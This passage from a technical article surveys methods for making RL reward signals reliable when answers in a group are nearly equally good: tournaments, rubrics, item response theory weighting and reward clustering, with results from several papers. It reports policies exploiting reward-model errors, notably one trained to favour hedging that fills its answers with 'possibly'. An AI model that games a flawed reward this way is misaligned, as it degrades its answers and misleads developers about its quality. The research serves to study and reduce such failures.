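Repeating the tournament doesn't help with equally good answers if the method then rescales the results. Over many tournaments, eight equally good reports would win about the same number of points, but Yang and colleagues rescale the totals so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0. A report that comes first by luck therefore still scores 1. Without this rescaling or GRPO's division, the gaps in average points would shrink as the number of tournaments grew. Repetition also doesn't correct a preference for greetings.

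#### Ignoring small gaps

In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to ignore small differences between attempts. They train agents to fix software bugs, where tests show whether each attempt passed or failed. The policy itself compares pairs of failed attempts at the same bug, using the correct fix as a guide, and rates each preference as slight, clear or strong. A Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into one score per attempt. Wu and colleagues standardise these scores within the group and give no extra reward to attempts within half a standard deviation of the mean.

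Standardising the scores before applying the zone removes the size of the original gaps, so the zone can't separate a group of nearly equal attempts from a group with large differences. Even if the scores were only normally distributed noise, about five attempts in eight would fall outside the zone, and a later step would scale the largest reward back up to its maximum.

That maximum is 0.15, compared with 1 for passing the tests, so a failed attempt can't earn more than a successful one. Ranking mistakes therefore do limited harm in a group with both passes and failures. If every attempt fails, GRPO's division would cancel the limit, as it cancelled the coefficient on the prediction reward in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*.

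The method still helped a 14-billion-parameter model solve more problems on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair. After 400 steps, the model solved 34.7%, compared with 32.1% when it trained on test results alone. Random rewards of the same size did not produce this gain, which suggests that the comparisons found real differences between failed attempts. But failed attempts can differ a great deal, so this is weak evidence that comparisons can distinguish near-duplicates of a good answer.

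### Rubrics that separate strong answers

A judge sometimes misses a difference between answers because its instructions don't specify what to check. A rubric splits the judgement into weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that an answer meets. For a Kyoto plan, the criteria might include staying within the budget and checking opening hours. If no criterion covers opening hours, the plan with the closed museum can get full marks.

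*Chasing the Tail*, whose theorem shows why errors among the best answers matter most, gives a way to write the missing criteria. A language model drafts a rubric from the prompt, then compares two strong answers and adds or sharpens criteria to capture how they differ. In the full version, the current rubric is used to score a pool of 16 answers from strong models, the top two become the next pair, and the process repeats. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until the model added a criterion for stating that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

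Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rubrics at different stages of refinement. The table gives its win rates against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Rubric | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
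| Refined with one pair of stronger answers | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four stronger pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four stronger pairs from varied models | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Better pairs and more pairs both helped on every set of prompts. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so part of the gain could reflect its biases. But scores on separate benchmarks with expert-written criteria also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351 in health and from 0.269 to 0.302 in finance. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

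Zhang and colleagues also checked how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. For pairs of strong answers, agreement rose from 40.3% with the initial rubric to 49.2% with four stronger pairs. For pairs of weaker answers, it rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. Ties count as mistakes in these figures, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. A new criterion that broke ties at random would be right half the time, so breaking ties in 18% of the pairs would raise agreement by 9 points without any better judgement. The higher win rates suggest that the new criteria did more than break ties at random.

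Finer rubrics also make it more likely that noise will create false differences between answers. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, had a judge repeat its verdicts on individual criteria and found that 1.27% of the verdicts differed from the majority. At that rate, if errors are independent, a group of eight answers has about a 40% chance of containing at least one such verdict when the rubric has five criteria, and about an 87% chance when it has 20.

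### Rubrics that change during training

*Chasing the Tail* finishes each rubric before training starts, using answers from other models. If the policy later learns to meet every criterion, its answers tie. A tie is safer than a random ranking, but the policy also stops learning from that prompt.

One remedy is to write new criteria as the answers change. DR Tulu, a deep research model from 2025, was trained with evolving rubrics, which a language model extends based on what distinguishes the policy's current answers. Online rubric elicitation, from the same year, finds new criteria by comparing the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy. In principle, writing new criteria this way suits a converged group best, since the criteria come from the differences that remain. But unlike fixed rubrics, it carries the risk that when the current answers are equally good, a model asked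 to find a difference will probably pick a trivial one, such as the greeting.

Other methods keep the criteria but change their weights. A criterion that every answer meets can't help rank them. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group, depending on the policy and dataset. POW3R and DIVA, two methods from 2026, give more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ.

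Yazdani and colleagues go further by treating a rubric like an exam. Item response theory, which test designers use to compare exam questions, gives each criterion $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. The chance that an answer of quality $z$ meets the criterion is

$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. Difficulty is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of passing, and discrimination is how sharply the chance rises around that point. The reward is the quality that best explains an answer's whole pattern of passes and failures, given a prior that favours average quality. Two answers that meet the same number of criteria can therefore get different rewards.

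The model also shows why an easy rubric stops being useful. A criterion that half of the answers pass carries about five times as much information about quality as an equally discriminating one that 98% pass. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, and Yazdani and colleagues update the network with the judge's latest verdicts after each policy step.

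One 4-billion-parameter policy met 1.7 percentage points more criteria when trained with the method than with GRPO and ordinary weights, averaged over four datasets, and 0.8 points more than with POW3R. With two other policies, the differences from GRPO were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each comparison used one training run per method. Updating the network during training added only 0.5 points over leaving it fixed. The clearest practical gain was faster judging, since using only the most informative half of the criteria cut judging time by about half and almost matched GRPO with the full rubric.

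Yazdani and colleagues also tested their method with wrong verdicts. When errors affected only some criteria, its rewards stayed closer to the error-free ones than a simple count of criteria did. When the judge was too lenient on long answers, the simple count did better. Weighting criteria can reduce the effect of a few unreliable ones, but it can't correct a preference that affects the whole rubric. The method also assumes that all criteria measure one kind of quality, which is doubtful when, say, a more detailed Kyoto plan is also harder to read.

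### Merging scores that are too close

Reward clustering, Viswanathan and colleagues' method for giving equally good answers equal rewards, works with an existing reward model and needs no new training. It scores each answer in a group four more times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's units. The variation between these runs gives an estimate $\hat\sigma_i$ of how uncertain the score $\hat\mu_i$ is. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the chance that two of them really lie within a distance $\Delta$ of each other is

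$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d+\Delta}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-\Delta}{s}\right)$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two scores and $s$ is the uncertainty of that gap, with $s^2=\hat\sigma_i^2+\hat\sigma_j^2$.

The method groups answers so that this chance is above a threshold for every pair in a cluster. It then replaces each answer's score with its cluster's rank, so answers in the same cluster get the same whole-number reward. If the whole group forms one cluster, every advantage is zero. Because $\Delta$ applies to the original scores, before GRPO's division, clustering can detect a group in which every gap is small, which Wu and colleagues' zone can't do.

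The extra scoring increases training time by 15%. More dropout runs would increase it further, and Viswanathan and colleagues found no benefit from them. The thresholds also have to suit the reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues used a $\Delta$ of 10 for the two Skywork models and 0.08 for ArmoRM, and chose the thresholds using only 13 handwritten prompts.

Merging removes small errors, but it also removes small differences that were real and leaves large errors in place, as the Wimbledon scores show. With a $\Delta$ of 10 and little variation under dropout, Novak Djokovic and Barbora Strýcová would share a cluster, as they should. But Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, would share one with Jack Sock, who won no title, because their scores are only 0.5 apart. Farah would still rank below Djokovic because the reward model's error between them is 18 points.

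The same trade-off appears on RewardBench 2's Ties prompts. For GRM, one of the four reward models tested, clustering raised specificity from 41% to 79% but lowered discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. Skywork V1 changed less. Its specificity rose from 42% to 53%, and its discriminative ability fell from 99% to 97%.

#### The hedging experiment

Viswanathan and colleagues built a known, fixed error into a reward model to test whether merging protects a policy from it. Most of the model's training pairs contrasted an answer that followed the instructions with one that didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the answers were equally correct, and the label favoured the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe".

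Policies trained on the raw scores got better at following instructions at first, then worse. With 20% hedging pairs, they filled their answers with hedges. One policy, asked a riddle, answered early on that it was a casino, "possibly a nightclub or a bar", and later put "possibly" into almost every clause. With clustered rewards, the policy hedged less and settled on a sensible answer, and its instruction-following did not decline. Clipping extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

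The experiment suits the method because the reward model learned the preference for hedging from a minority of its training pairs. Hedging therefore probably produced smaller score gaps than correctness did, so a threshold could separate the two. A preference strong enough to produce gaps above the threshold would remain after merging.

#### Four reward models and two penalties

In a more realistic test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts. They used four public reward models, each with KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05, and ran every setting three times. They measured instruction-following and two kinds of mathematics, which gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. Clustering did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and there was no clear difference in the other 14.

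Much of the benefit of clustering on the harder mathematics test came from limiting the accuracy lost during training. The model solved 47.2% of the problems before training. With GRM and the weaker penalty, training on raw scores lowered this to 39.5%, while training on clustered scores lowered it only to 45.9%. With ArmoRM and the stronger penalty, accuracy fell to 20.8% with raw scores and 45.1% with clustered scores. With Skywork V1 and the stronger penalty, clustering made little difference, since raw scores already raised accuracy to 51.9% and clustered scores raised it to 52.6%.

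In one of the 14 level results, with Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average was 51.6% with raw scores but only 33.4% with clustering. The difference was statistically unclear because one of the three clustered runs failed, resulting in a standard deviation of 28 points. In that run, the policy answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question. Policies trained on raw scores sometimes failed in the same way, but three runs are too few to rule out that clustering sometimes makes this failure more likely.

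### Matching the method to the failure

The right method depends on why a group's scores are unreliable. Rescoring the same answers and asking several careful raters to compare them would distinguish most of the causes.

| What the checks find | Method to try | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner, but the judge's scores change from round to round | Side-by-side comparison with ties allowed, or repeated scoring | Preferences that the judge shows every time |
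| Raters agree on a winner, but the scores are stable and nearly tied | Rubrics refined on strong, recent answers | Differences that raters notice but can't put into words |
| Raters are evenly split, but the scores differ | Merging close scores | Spurious gaps wider than the threshold |
| Raters agree on a winner, and the reward model consistently prefers the other answer | New preference labels, with a KL penalty in the meantime | Errors in answers that nobody has labelled |

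Forced ranking is a poor choice when all the answers in a group may be equally good, so a developer who uses tournaments should first check whether the group contains a real difference. Rubric refinement and merging can also work against each other. In a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria, a new criterion about opening hours changes the score by 0.05. If the merging threshold is larger than 0.05, the plan that includes the closed museum again gets the same reward as the plan that doesn't.
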